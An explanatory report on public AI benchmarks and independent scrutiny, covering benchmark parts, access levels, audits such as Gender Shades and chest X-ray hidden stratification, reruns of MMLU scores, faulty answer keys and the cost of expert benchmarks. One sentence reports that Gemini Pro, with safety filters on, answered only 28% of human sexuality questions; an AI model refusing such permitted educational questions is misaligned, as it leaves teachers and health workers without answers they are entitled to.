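# Public access to AI evaluation benchmarks and independent scrutiny of AI systems

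## What is an AI benchmark, and which parts of it can be public?

An AI benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to measure and compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes a benchmark as a combination of test data and metrics that represents some task. The test data must be separate from the data the developer used to train the system. The metric turns the system's outputs into a number.

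Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks play a part in showing that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. But developers choose which scores the public sees. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025 and found 231 highlighted benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, so a reader comparing two companies' models will often find no common test. What an outsider can do with a score depends partly on how much of the benchmark is public.

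### From one question to an average

The simplest items have a single right answer. In one puzzle from bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. The puzzle also includes some facts about sheep and cats. The question is what Emily is afraid of, and the answer key is one word, "mouse". A program compares the model's answer with the key and awards one point or none. The model's accuracy is the share of items it got right.

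Benchmarks in law and medicine often use a rubric, a list of criteria by which a grader marks an open-ended answer. A lawyer's advice can reach the right conclusion for bad reasons, and two good answers can look quite different. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 850 questions on Chinese legal practice, with about 12,500 rubric criteria, and prints one case in some detail. A couple divorced on paper in 2025 to qualify to buy a home while keeping their public rental housing, but they went on living together. The question is who owns the lottery winnings that came afterwards.

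The rubric for this case has 80 points. The model's answer earned all 10 points for its correct conclusion that the two own the winnings jointly in equal shares. It earned 10 of 20 for the facts, losing some points because it omitted the motive for the divorce. It earned 24 of 30 for the reasoning, which challenged a receipt in the case as the product of fraud and overlooked the argument from serious misunderstanding. It earned only 5 of 20 for the statutes because it cited the Civil Code article on presumed joint ownership but not the one on dividing jointly owned property. The total was 49. A grader without the rubric gave the same answer 76.5.

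The grader in both cases was itself a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Shi and colleagues chose it by having three legal experts mark a sample of answers and checking which candidate's marks followed theirs most closely. The choice mattered. On questions that imitate a client's first consultation, the marks of the winning candidate, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, had a correlation of 0.86 with the experts' marks; for GPT-5.1 the figure was 0.47. (Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was also one of the 24 models under test.)

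Next comes the averaging. If *s* is the score on a rubric criterion and *m* the most that the criterion can earn, the scoring rate is

scoring rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N),

which for the lottery case is 49/80, or about 61%. PLawBench has three kinds of task, and the overall score weights them 2 for consultation, 5 for case analysis and 3 for drafting documents. With these weights GPT-5.2 comes first, at 69.67. The stated reason for the weights is the number of questions in each task, but the actual counts are 60, 750 and 40. Weighting the same published averages by those counts puts Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of GPT-5.2, by 67.8 to 67.4. No model has answered anything differently. Only the rule for adding up has changed, and it is possible to notice this because the rule and the task averages are both in print.

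Other benchmarks calculate scores differently. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of 1,100 tasks in law and finance, experts give each criterion a weight from −10 to +10. A model can therefore lose points for what it includes, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the tax code. Each criterion is either met or not, and the final score is the mean over all tasks, clipped to between 0 and 1.

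### The parts, and who can see them

The lottery case has passed through five things that the owner of a benchmark can publish or withhold separately.

| Part | What it holds | In the lottery case |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The text that the system receives | The couple's story and the request for advice |
| Answer key or rubric | The right answer, or the criteria and their points | 80 points for conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes |
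| Scoring code | The program or instructions that award points, and the averaging rule | The instructions to the grading model and the 2:5:3 weights |
| Item-level results | Each system's answer and score on each item | The model's full answer and its 49 points |
| Design documents | What the authors want to measure, who wrote the items, and the evidence that the test works | The account of legal skills, the 39 experts' qualifications, the check against human graders |

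Owners publish different combinations of a benchmark's parts. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, publishes its rubric, the instructions to the grading model and the scores for each rubric dimension. It withholds the graders' written comments because a comment might identify the student whose exam answer served as the human comparison.

Item-level results are the part most often missing, although every test run produces them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes how evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the average. The same researchers have built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. A related project, *Every Eval Ever* (2026), offers a common format for publishing results with the settings used to obtain them, because scores are hard to compare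 when the settings are unknown.

Debates about openness often rely on a coarser division. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues separate a benchmark's content from its design. Content means the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching an output to the key, and the procedure for combining many scores into one. Design means the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure (which psychologists call the construct) and the evidence linking scores to it. The design can be public while the content stays private. For example, the College Board, which owns the SAT, the American college admission test, keeps the live questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

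Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public, but they are inconsistent about where scoring rules belong. They first count them as content, then later list scoring criteria among the things a transparent design should reveal. The first definition is better because developers can aim at a known scoring rule just as they can at known questions. Truong and colleagues make this point themselves about Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots and a published formula turns the votes into a ranking. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) takes a similar position on benchmarks that regulators rely on. It proposes disclosing where the items came from, who wrote them and how old they are, but not necessarily the items in current use.

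For the content itself there are roughly four levels of access.

A public benchmark is one whose content anyone can download, as with PLawBench. A gated benchmark is available to anyone who meets stated conditions, such as training in handling patient data. Gating especially suits medicine. The medical branch of HELM, a large and otherwise very open benchmark suite from Stanford, withholds certain items to comply with health data rules, and a gate could let qualified researchers see such items. At the third level, the owner publishes most of the benchmark but holds back a set of tasks. PRBench has 1,100 public tasks and a further private set for detecting whether later models have trained on the public ones.

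A private benchmark is the least open kind, since only its owner or a few chosen parties can see its content. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started one such programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. Data providers supply unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment (NIST, 2026). It then publishes each model's name and score, the metric and the measurement uncertainty. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first three tests concern quantum dots, genomics and events in video.

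All of these arrangements exist side by side. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated the field as it was in 2024 and 2025 with 13 imaginary benchmarks, of which eight were public, three partly private and two wholly private. A benchmark's owner can also keep the items secret for a fixed period and then release them, but making public items secret again is hardly possible once copies are in circulation.

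The usual reason for keeping test items secret is to prevent contamination. A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them, which lets the model score well from memory. Saturation is a separate problem that can affect secret tests too. A benchmark is saturated when nearly all of the best systems do well on it, so it no longer tells them apart.

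### Who the outsiders are, and what they lack

Independent scrutiny is the examination of a system by people its developer does not employ, control or choose. An auditor the developer picks is therefore not independent under this definition, though the auditor may do honest work. Examination by a rival company does count, even though the rival has its own motives.

Academics are the outsiders who appear most often in the literature. Buyers are a larger group that includes hospitals, law firms, and the procurement staff whom NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists as users of evaluation reports. Regulators need to know whether a company's claims are accurate, and professional bodies such as bar associations have to tell their members which tools they can responsibly use. Journalists pass results on to everyone else. Baack and colleagues cite research finding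 that news coverage of AI tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. This suggests that journalists have few independent figures to check a press release against, or rarely use them.

AI systems also affect people who don't use them, such as a tenant whose application an AI tool screens. These people rarely run tests themselves and mostly depend on organisations to speak for them. For example, civil rights and civil society groups signed the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) to try to influence how evaluators test models. Item-level results would directly help the people affected, since they could look for cases like their own.

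Most of these groups want a field in which somebody has measured the products on sale and published the findings. In *There is no free benchmark*, a July 2026 article on AI in law, Guha, Zhang and colleagues call such a field legible. A field is legible if there is public benchmarking information about the systems in common use there, and illegible if that information is insufficient, inaccurate or unrepresentative. They add that legibility depends partly on the audience, because a profession gains little from figures that none of its members can interpret.

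Guha and colleagues distinguish a lack of legibility from two more familiar complaints, opacity and a lack of developer transparency. A model is opaque when nobody can say what rules it follows or why it gave a particular answer. A developer lacks transparency when it does not reveal how it built the system, what it was aiming for, where customers use the system or what internal checks it ran. Legibility concerns only the model's performance. Outsiders could learn from repeated tests how often a model invents a court case, even if the model were opaque and its developer secretive. If a developer published its model and training methods in full but nobody had tested the model on legal work, lawyers would still not know whether to rely on it. Guha and colleagues draw a comparison with drug trials, which are necessary because a drug's molecular structure does not show whether it is safe.

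Legibility is also distinct from having public benchmarks. In the article, "public benchmarking" means benchmarking whose results the public can see. One of its models is NIST's testing of face recognition, which dates back to 1994 and has made that market far easier to judge, even though NIST runs the tests on private data. Conversely, legal questions may be available on the open web without anyone having used them to test the research tools that law firms buy.

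### Two versions of the claim

The claim that outsiders need public benchmarks has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, people outside the company cannot examine an AI system properly without the questions, answer keys and scoring rules, whatever other advantages they have. Truong and colleagues report a similar view, though they do not share it. On that view, any hidden component invites bias, weakens community oversight and favours those with privileged access. In the weak version, public benchmarks lower the cost for some people who could have tested a system anyway, and allow others to test one who otherwise could not.

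A single well-documented case in which outsiders examined a system thoroughly without public test content would refute the strong version but not the weak one. The weak version depends on how far costs fall, how many more people join in, and whether these gains last once developers have had time to train on the released items. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for sealed exams, similarly says that a closed benchmark can delay overfitting to the test but is harder to audit and access.

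What an outsider needs also depends on what they want to check. Anyone with a chatbot account can test the chatbot on new questions. Checking a company's reported score of 70% is harder, because that score came from particular questions and a particular scoring rule. So even if outsiders need public benchmark content to audit a score, they may not need it to audit the system.

Independent scrutiny requires more than a benchmark. Evaluators need access to the system, and Guha and colleagues point out that most legal AI products are available only to institutional customers such as law firms. Evaluators also need money to run the system and pay people to read its output, and expertise in both testing and the field concerned. Each item in PLawBench, for example, took an average of three hours of legal experts' work. The gap between developers and outside evaluators in money, experts, computing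 power and access is called resource asymmetry. In law, client confidentiality also often keeps academics from seeing how practitioners use the tools, and so from knowing which questions a realistic test should include.

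## What can outsiders learn from an open benchmark that a published score hides?

Suppose that systems A and B each get 900 of 1,000 test cases right, so both developers can truthfully report a score of 90%. Suppose also that 100 of the cases belong to a subgroup, such as patients with an unusual form of a disease. System A's errors are spread evenly, so it is right on 90% of those patients. System B makes 60 of its 100 errors in the subgroup, so it is right on only 40% of those patients and about 96% of everyone else.

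An overall score is an average of the subgroup scores, weighted by each subgroup's share of the test. If *a* is the overall accuracy and *w* is a subgroup's share of the cases, then accuracy in that subgroup can be as low as

1 − (1 − *a*)/*w*,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With an overall score of 90%, a subgroup containing half the cases must score at least 80%, and a subgroup containing a quarter must score at least 60%. A subgroup containing a tenth or less could score zero. To find out whether it does, an outsider needs the result for each case and enough information about the cases to sort them.

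### Finding out whom a system fails

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a photographed face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined existing benchmarks, including IJB-A, a US government set of face images that then covered 500 public figures. They labelled each person's skin type and found that 59.4% were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

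They then built a more balanced benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women hold a large share of the seats there. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six points, and the researchers counted the top three as darker. They ran the programs in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

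| Group | Share of faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The bottom row depends heavily on who is in the test. If the parliamentarians had been mixed in the same proportions as the people in IJB-A, the same group error rates would have given Microsoft an overall error of about 2.2% instead of 6.3%, and IBM about 5.1% instead of 12.1%. (Real results on IJB-A would differ, since its photographs vary more in pose and lighting.)

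Many of the African photographs were worse, which could have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had sharp, consistent portraits of people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program made no errors on the South African men or lighter-skinned women, but it got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reran the same benchmark in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies the original audit had left out. Amazon's misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%, though their overall error rates were only 8.66% and 6.60%.

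This suggests that naming the three companies publicly pushed them to act. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The three named companies could also download the photographs before the second test, so part of their improvement may be specific to those faces.

Buolamwini and Gebru needed products that anyone could use and a set of faces with the right labels, but no test data from the companies. None of the companies gave accuracy figures on existing benchmarks in its documentation.

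### When nobody has recorded the subgroup

Skin type and sex were obvious things to check, but sometimes the attribute that matters is missing from the data, and somebody has to look at the items to discover it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients.

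They used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well an existing model detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.87, in line with published results.

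A radiologist then looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. No label in the dataset recorded drains, so the radiologist added one to every X-ray in the test set. With a drain in the picture, the AUC was 0.94. Without one it was 0.77. The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment. It did worst on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger, and they made up only 20% of the positive cases. (If the model had ranked both groups against the same healthy X-rays, the overall AUC would be about 0.91, so the three figures may not rest on exactly the same cases.)

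Later work supports this explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found in two public X-ray collections that models consistently rated a collapsed lung as more likely when a drain was visible. This was true for both men and women, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

Reading through mistakes is slow and depends on the reader noticing a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried two alternatives. First, they listed the important subgroups in advance and labeled them all. On hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, this showed that a model which caught 98.1% of fractures overall caught only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Second, they had a clustering program group the cases automatically. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the cases in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors, but the method found nothing useful on a set of bone X-rays.

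Finding a model's failures automatically remains difficult. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that sorting cases by recorded attributes cannot reveal a failure caused by a feature of the image signal that is missing from clinical records. Clustering cases by the model's internal representation can also miss such failures, because training teaches networks to ignore this kind of variation. An outsider who has only a spreadsheet of ages, sexes and scores would therefore miss some failures that someone with the images could see.

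### Rerunning a developer's claim

In December 2023, Google reported that its largest new model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. This was the first score above 89.8%, the figure that MMLU's makers give for human experts. The previous best was 86.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-4.

The two models had taken the test in different ways. GPT-4 saw five solved examples and then answered, a procedure known as 5-shot. For Gemini Ultra, Google generated 32 chains of reasoning per question and used the most common answer, or the model's direct answer if agreement was too weak. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, gives both models' scores under each procedure. Gemini Ultra led 90.04% to 87.29% with 32 chains each, but GPT-4 led 86.4% to 83.7% with five examples each.

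Guha and colleagues write that Gemini's advantage disappeared when both models were re-evaluated under standardised conditions, but the source they cite did not rerun Gemini Ultra. That source, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024), quotes Google's own 5-shot figure. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) could not test Gemini Ultra either, because Google had not yet released it to the public. A careful reader could find the reversal in Google's own table, but the public questions did not help outsiders who had no access to the model.

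Outsiders did rerun the models they could access. Mai and Liang tested 25 of them on all 57 subjects, using the same five examples per subject and nearly identical instructions. Their scores ranged from 5.0 points below to 1.8 points above those the developers had reported.

Their results also show a pattern they do not discuss. All eight models that were available only through a company's servers, including GPT-4 and five versions of Anthropic's Claude, scored 1.4 to 5.0 points below their reported figures. Of the 17 models that anyone could download, 13 scored slightly above their reported figures, and only one fell short by more than 0.2 points. These differences changed some rankings. Google's PaLM 2 led Meta's Llama 3 70B by 81.2% to 79.5% on the developers' figures, but trailed it by 78.6% to 79.3% in the rerun.

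The companies did not necessarily inflate their scores. Mai and Liang mention that OpenAI and Google had tested internal versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders could not get. A standard prompt may also suit some models badly. Claude 3, for example, tended to reply in full sentences until the researchers told it to answer with a single letter.

Reruns can also disagree with each other. For Gemini Pro, a smaller model, Google reported 71.8% with five examples, Mai and Liang got 70.0%, and Akter and colleagues got 65.22%. Akter and colleagues attribute their lower figure to differences in prompts. They also counted a reply as wrong if it did not begin with the letter of the answer. A third party can settle such a disagreement only by looking at the prompts and replies, which both outside groups published.

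The individual replies also revealed details that were missing from all three averages. Akter and colleagues found that Gemini Pro chose option D far more often than the other options, while the other models spread their choices more evenly. With Google's safety filters switched on, Gemini Pro answered only 28% of the questions on human sexuality, which a teacher or health worker choosing a model would probably want to know.

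### Finding faults in the test

An outsider may also discover that the model was right and the answer key was wrong. Errors in the key lower the score of a perfect system and can change how imperfect systems rank. Suppose the key is wrong on 40 of 1,000 questions. A system that answers every question correctly will score 96%. A system that correctly answers 950 of the other 960 questions and matches 20 of the 40 wrong answers, perhaps because it memorised them, will score 97%.

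A few faulty questions matter most when the leading systems have similar scores. MMLU Pro is a harder successor to MMLU. On September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *MMLU Pro leaderboard* (2026) with 92.38%, and Claude Opus 5 was second with 91.59%. If 1% of the questions had wrong answer keys, they would outnumber the questions separating the two models. Vals AI now lists the benchmark as archived.

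*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked MMLU's questions and answers for mistakes, and also tested whether language models could find them. The models' success varied widely between subjects, so evaluators can't safely leave this job to models from 2024. Newer models may well do better.

In medicine, the share of faulty labels can be large. MURA is a public set of bone and joint X-rays that labels each case as normal or abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared these labels with a radiologist's later reading of the images. 92% of the fractures were labeled abnormal, but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were. The other 40% were labeled normal, so a model that detected the disease in them would lose points. Whether these labels are mistakes depends on what the test is for. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that make little difference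 to treatment.

ChestX-ray14 has a similar weakness, since its makers extracted the labels from written radiology reports and did not check them image by image. Some of the images labeled as collapsed lungs show lungs that doctors had already drained. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such problems affect comparisons between models. They ran five models on ChestX-ray14 and then on SIIM-ACR, another public collection, where radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung on the image. The model Lingshu found 67% of the collapsed lungs in the first collection and 86% in the second. MedGemma found 38% and 47%. Two other models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, found none in either.

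Two of the models scored higher on the collection with better labels, and the ranking did not change. This gives more reason to trust the ranking than the absolute scores. The patients also differed between the two collections, so the labels may not explain the whole increase.

The scoring code can also be wrong. BIG-Bench Hard is a public set of reasoning tasks, and a widely used program for scoring it searched each reply for the exact words "So the answer is". Akter and colleagues noticed that some models got no credit for choosing the right option because they gave it in a different form, such as "answer: (B)", so they rewrote the rule for multiple-choice questions. The mismatch between PLawBench's question counts and its weights is a similar fault.

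Sometimes the test is accurate but much too easy. Paxton AI, a legal technology company, announced that it had scored over 94% on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". A lawyer who saw only that score could not have known how easy the test was. Guha and colleagues point out that it asks only whether one court case explicitly overruled another, and that very simple word-counting models are nearly perfect at this.

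### Asking old items a new question

The makers of a dataset cannot foresee everything people will want to learn from it. When ChestX-ray14 came out in 2017, researchers used it to train and test programs that assign labels to images. In 2026, Kale and Bajwa used it to study whether models that discuss images in fluent prose can detect the signs of a disease as well as describe them.

They sorted the X-rays by two sexes, three age bands, seven findings, and whether the finding was present. They drew 72 images for each of the 84 combinations, for a total of 6,048 questions. Every demographic group therefore had the same mix of diseases, unlike in the original collection. The models had to answer yes or no and then explain their answer.

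HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" to all 432 X-rays with a collapsed lung. Their explanations sounded competent. Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, described the clear space a collapsed lung would leave by the chest wall, then wrote that it was absent. Kale and Bajwa tried four prompts, full-resolution images, and patients with no other condition, but Qwen2.5-VL still found no cases. A version about ten times as large found 19 of the 432.

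The paper's title refers to aggregate accuracy hiding such failures. These two models are weak examples of that, because their overall accuracies of 53.4% and 51.8%, on a test where guessing gives 50%, would already have given a buyer reason to avoid them. The two best models are a more useful example. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8% against 62.0% for Lingshu, but it missed 62% of the collapsed lungs, while Lingshu missed 33%. MedGemma also caught 95% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, but raised a false alarm on 68% of the patients who did not have it. A hospital choosing a model for emergency triage might reasonably prefer Lingshu despite its lower overall accuracy.

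Kale and Bajwa could also investigate the cause, because the models' parameters were public. On X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, Qwen2.5-VL gave "yes" an average probability of only 2.6%, so it was not narrowly missing the right answer. Yet a simple classifier trained on its internal activity could pick out the collapsed lungs, so the information was in the network but did not reach the answer. Public test images alone could not have established this. Outsiders cannot do the same with the leading commercial models, whose parameters are secret, and the results for these smaller models do not show how the commercial ones would perform.

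### Why the results matter as much as the questions

Anyone with the questions can in principle produce new results, but this costs money, and the system may have changed or disappeared. After *Gender Shades*, all three companies replaced their programs within months, so nobody could have repeated the 2017 test on the versions that Buolamwini and Gebru used. A new analysis of those versions would require records of the original outputs.

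Item-level results also help readers judge whether a small difference between two systems is real. Suppose system C gets 910 of 1,000 questions right and system D gets 900. In one scenario, C alone is right on 12 questions and D alone is right on 2. If the two were equally good, each of these 14 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. In another scenario, C alone is right on 60 questions and D alone on 50. Equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Both scenarios give the same totals, so a reader who has only the totals cannot tell which one occurred.

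What outsiders can learn also depends on how detailed the results are. In 2017, IBM's program returned a confidence score with each answer, while Microsoft's and Face++'s returned only "male" or "female". Outsiders could see that IBM's program was least confident about darker-skinned women. They could not work out how the balance of errors in the other two programs would shift if the companies changed their thresholds. Calculating AUC also requires a score for each case.

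In 2023 Burnell and colleagues proposed in the journal *Science* that AI researchers report their results item by item. Some already did, including Stanford CRFM, whose free software *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* runs many benchmarks in a standard way and has a web page where users can inspect individual prompts and responses. Mai and Liang's MMLU results are available this way, so a reader who doubts a score can look up the exact prompt and the model's response. Google published no such record for Gemini, and Akter and colleagues complained that this limited what others could reproduce or analyse.

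HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. The newer projects described earlier, the OpenEval archive and the shared format of *Every Eval Ever*, aim to collect results from many evaluators instead of running everything through one group's software. This could spread the work, but it relies on evaluators choosing to contribute, and developers with more to hide have less reason to contribute.

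Item-by-item results have some value even without the questions. An outsider could use them to see that two systems fail on the same 50 items, or to run the coin-toss comparison above. But nobody could tell from the results alone that all 50 items were X-rays without a chest drain, or that their answer keys were wrong.

### Does anyone actually look?

A sceptic could still object that hardly anyone examines the data, so publishing it achieves little. Some evidence supports this view. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed roughly 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024, or around ten a year, although almost 55% appeared in 2023 or later. In 2025 alone, according to Baack and colleagues, developers highlighted more than twice as many benchmarks as there were studies in that review.

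However, the figure of 100 is a poor measure of how often people audit test data. Eriksson and colleagues followed citations from well-known papers instead of searching databases, and they generally left out papers that introduce new benchmarks, many of which criticise older ones. They also focused on general weaknesses rather than faults in individual benchmarks. On the other hand, many of the papers they included are about the culture or politics of testing and involve no inspection of test items. The true number of audits could be well above or below ten a year.

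The incentives to do this work are weak. Guha and colleagues note that academic venues reward the first benchmark for a task but give little credit for testing newer systems on it or making small corrections. Audits can also come late. The paper about chest drains appeared two years after ChestX-ray14 was released, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* appeared four years after MMLU. People relied on scores from both benchmarks in the meantime.

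The auditors in this section were mostly academics at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Adelaide, with some co-authors from industry. Several audits also needed a medical specialist. Kale and Bajwa, however, describe themselves as independent researchers. They could do their study because the X-rays, the radiologists' outlines and the models were all available to download. With private data, they would have had to persuade a hospital or a company to give them access.

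Having few auditors is also less of a problem than it seems, because everyone can use what one of them finds. It took a radiologist to notice the chest drains in 2019. Seven years later, Kale and Bajwa knew from that work to check for drains and chose their second dataset partly to deal with them.

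## What does it cost to build and run a benchmark in an expert field?

Kale and Bajwa could test X-ray models without a hospital's help because other people had already paid radiologists to outline the collapsed lungs. For a new benchmark, someone has to pay for writing the items, checking them, running the systems and grading the answers. The cost of writing and checking depends mainly on how many hours the experts spend, as does the cost of grading unless a program can do it. The cost of running depends mostly on how much text the systems read and write.

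The largest cost depends on the type of task. For a test of written legal advice, running the AI systems costs almost nothing compared with paying the lawyers, but running AI agents on long tasks with software tools can cost as much as paying the experts.

### Writing and checking the items

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well chatbots handle conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark and compares the two, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about 185 criteria per physician. Language models generated most of the conversations, so the physicians mainly decided what a good reply should contain.

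PLawBench's 39 legal experts spent about three hours on each of its 850 items, or about 2,550 hours in total and 65 hours per expert.

Longer tasks take longer to write. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, describe 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each of which calls for a report of several pages. An expert spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, writing the question and 15 to 60 criteria and then marking three models' answers. (PLawBench's three hours may not cover the same steps.)

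Hourly rates vary widely. Wang and colleagues say only that they often paid more per hour than a full-time job in the same field pays. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists who label data.

As an illustration, suppose that a benchmark has 500 items, that each takes an expert 3 hours to write, and that the expert charges $150 an hour. The items then cost

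500 × 3 × $150 = $225,000.

At the oncologists' top rate, 500 items would cost $750,000. At $150 an hour and ProfBench's 15 hours per item, they would cost $1,125,000.

None of these sums includes checking. In ProfBench, reviewers had to approve each task at every stage, and they marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. This suggests that an expert's first draft is not good enough to publish, even when the expert has a doctorate and several years in the field. Having a second expert spend an hour checking each of the 500 items in the illustration would add $75,000.

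Buying work that already exists is much cheaper than commissioning it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in areas such as 3D design, architecture and video. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth about $144,000 in total. But the researchers mostly bought copies of finished work, for an average of $41 each. At that price, the 550 projects they first collected from freelancers cost about $22,550.

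Mazeika and colleagues then rejected more than half of those projects, and the $22,550 does not include the cost of the staff who reviewed and cleaned the rest. The method works only where professionals own their past work and are free to sell it. They released 10 of the 240 projects and kept the rest private to protect personal information and prevent contamination.

### Why law costs more

Guha and colleagues compare reading a chest X-ray with answering a question about eviction. An X-ray that shows pneumonia in Palo Alto would also show it in Tuscaloosa. But state and local law both govern evictions, so the right answer can differ between counties, and a new statute or court decision can change it. A thorough test might need a separate answer key for every county, every year. Twenty questions would need 1,000 answers to cover fifty counties with different rules, and a lawyer would have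 to recheck all 1,000 the following year, even if most had not changed.

Medicine has a milder form of this problem. *ClinConsensus* contains 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, written specifically for Chinese clinical practice because HealthBench's conversations are meant for a global audience. Treatment advice is harder to transfer between countries than X-ray reading, which is unusually portable.

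Lawyers may also disagree about what makes a good answer. How persuasive a brief is can depend on the judge and the opposing side, so a benchmark needs several graders to average out their preferences. PLawBench uses a language model as its grader, although it took legal experts to choose that model. It is an exception to Guha and colleagues' earlier claim that legal benchmarks have to rely on people to grade open-ended answers, whereas programs can test computer code automatically.

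Confidentiality makes realistic items expensive in both medicine and law. Before real patient records can be used in a medical test, someone must remove the names, dates and other details that could identify a patient, then check that nothing was missed. In law, attorney-client privilege and related rules keep much of the real material from researchers altogether. Even public law can be hard to collect. Guha and colleagues point out that in the United States, a small number of search companies provide comprehensive access to cases and statutes.

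Benchmark builders often avoid confidential material. HealthBench uses generated conversations, which do not require patient records. ProfBench's experts could use only documents available on the public internet. Mazeika and colleagues left most legal work out of the Remote Labor Index because of concerns about personal data. These choices save money, but they make the tests less like the work that doctors and lawyers do.

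### Running the systems

AI companies charge for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model reads or writes. A chatbot that answers a question once uses few tokens, but an agent may read files, run commands and revise its work dozens of times, and whoever runs the benchmark pays for the tokens used at every step.

The table lists some published costs of running one system on one benchmark. The ProfBench and HealthBench figures come from Wang and colleagues, the SWE-bench Verified figure comes from *EarlyEval* (2026), and the rest come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

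| Benchmark | What the system does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | Writes 16 reports for each of 40 professional tasks | $48 with OpenAI's o3 |
| HealthBench | Replies to health conversations | Up to $300 with o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | Several hundred dollars |
| GAIA | Answers questions that require web research | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 past data science competitions | About $5,500 |
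| PaperBench | Tries to reproduce 20 AI research papers | About $9,500 |

The most detailed public cost figures come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The tests took 21,730 rollouts (a rollout is one agent's attempt at one task) and cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per rollout.

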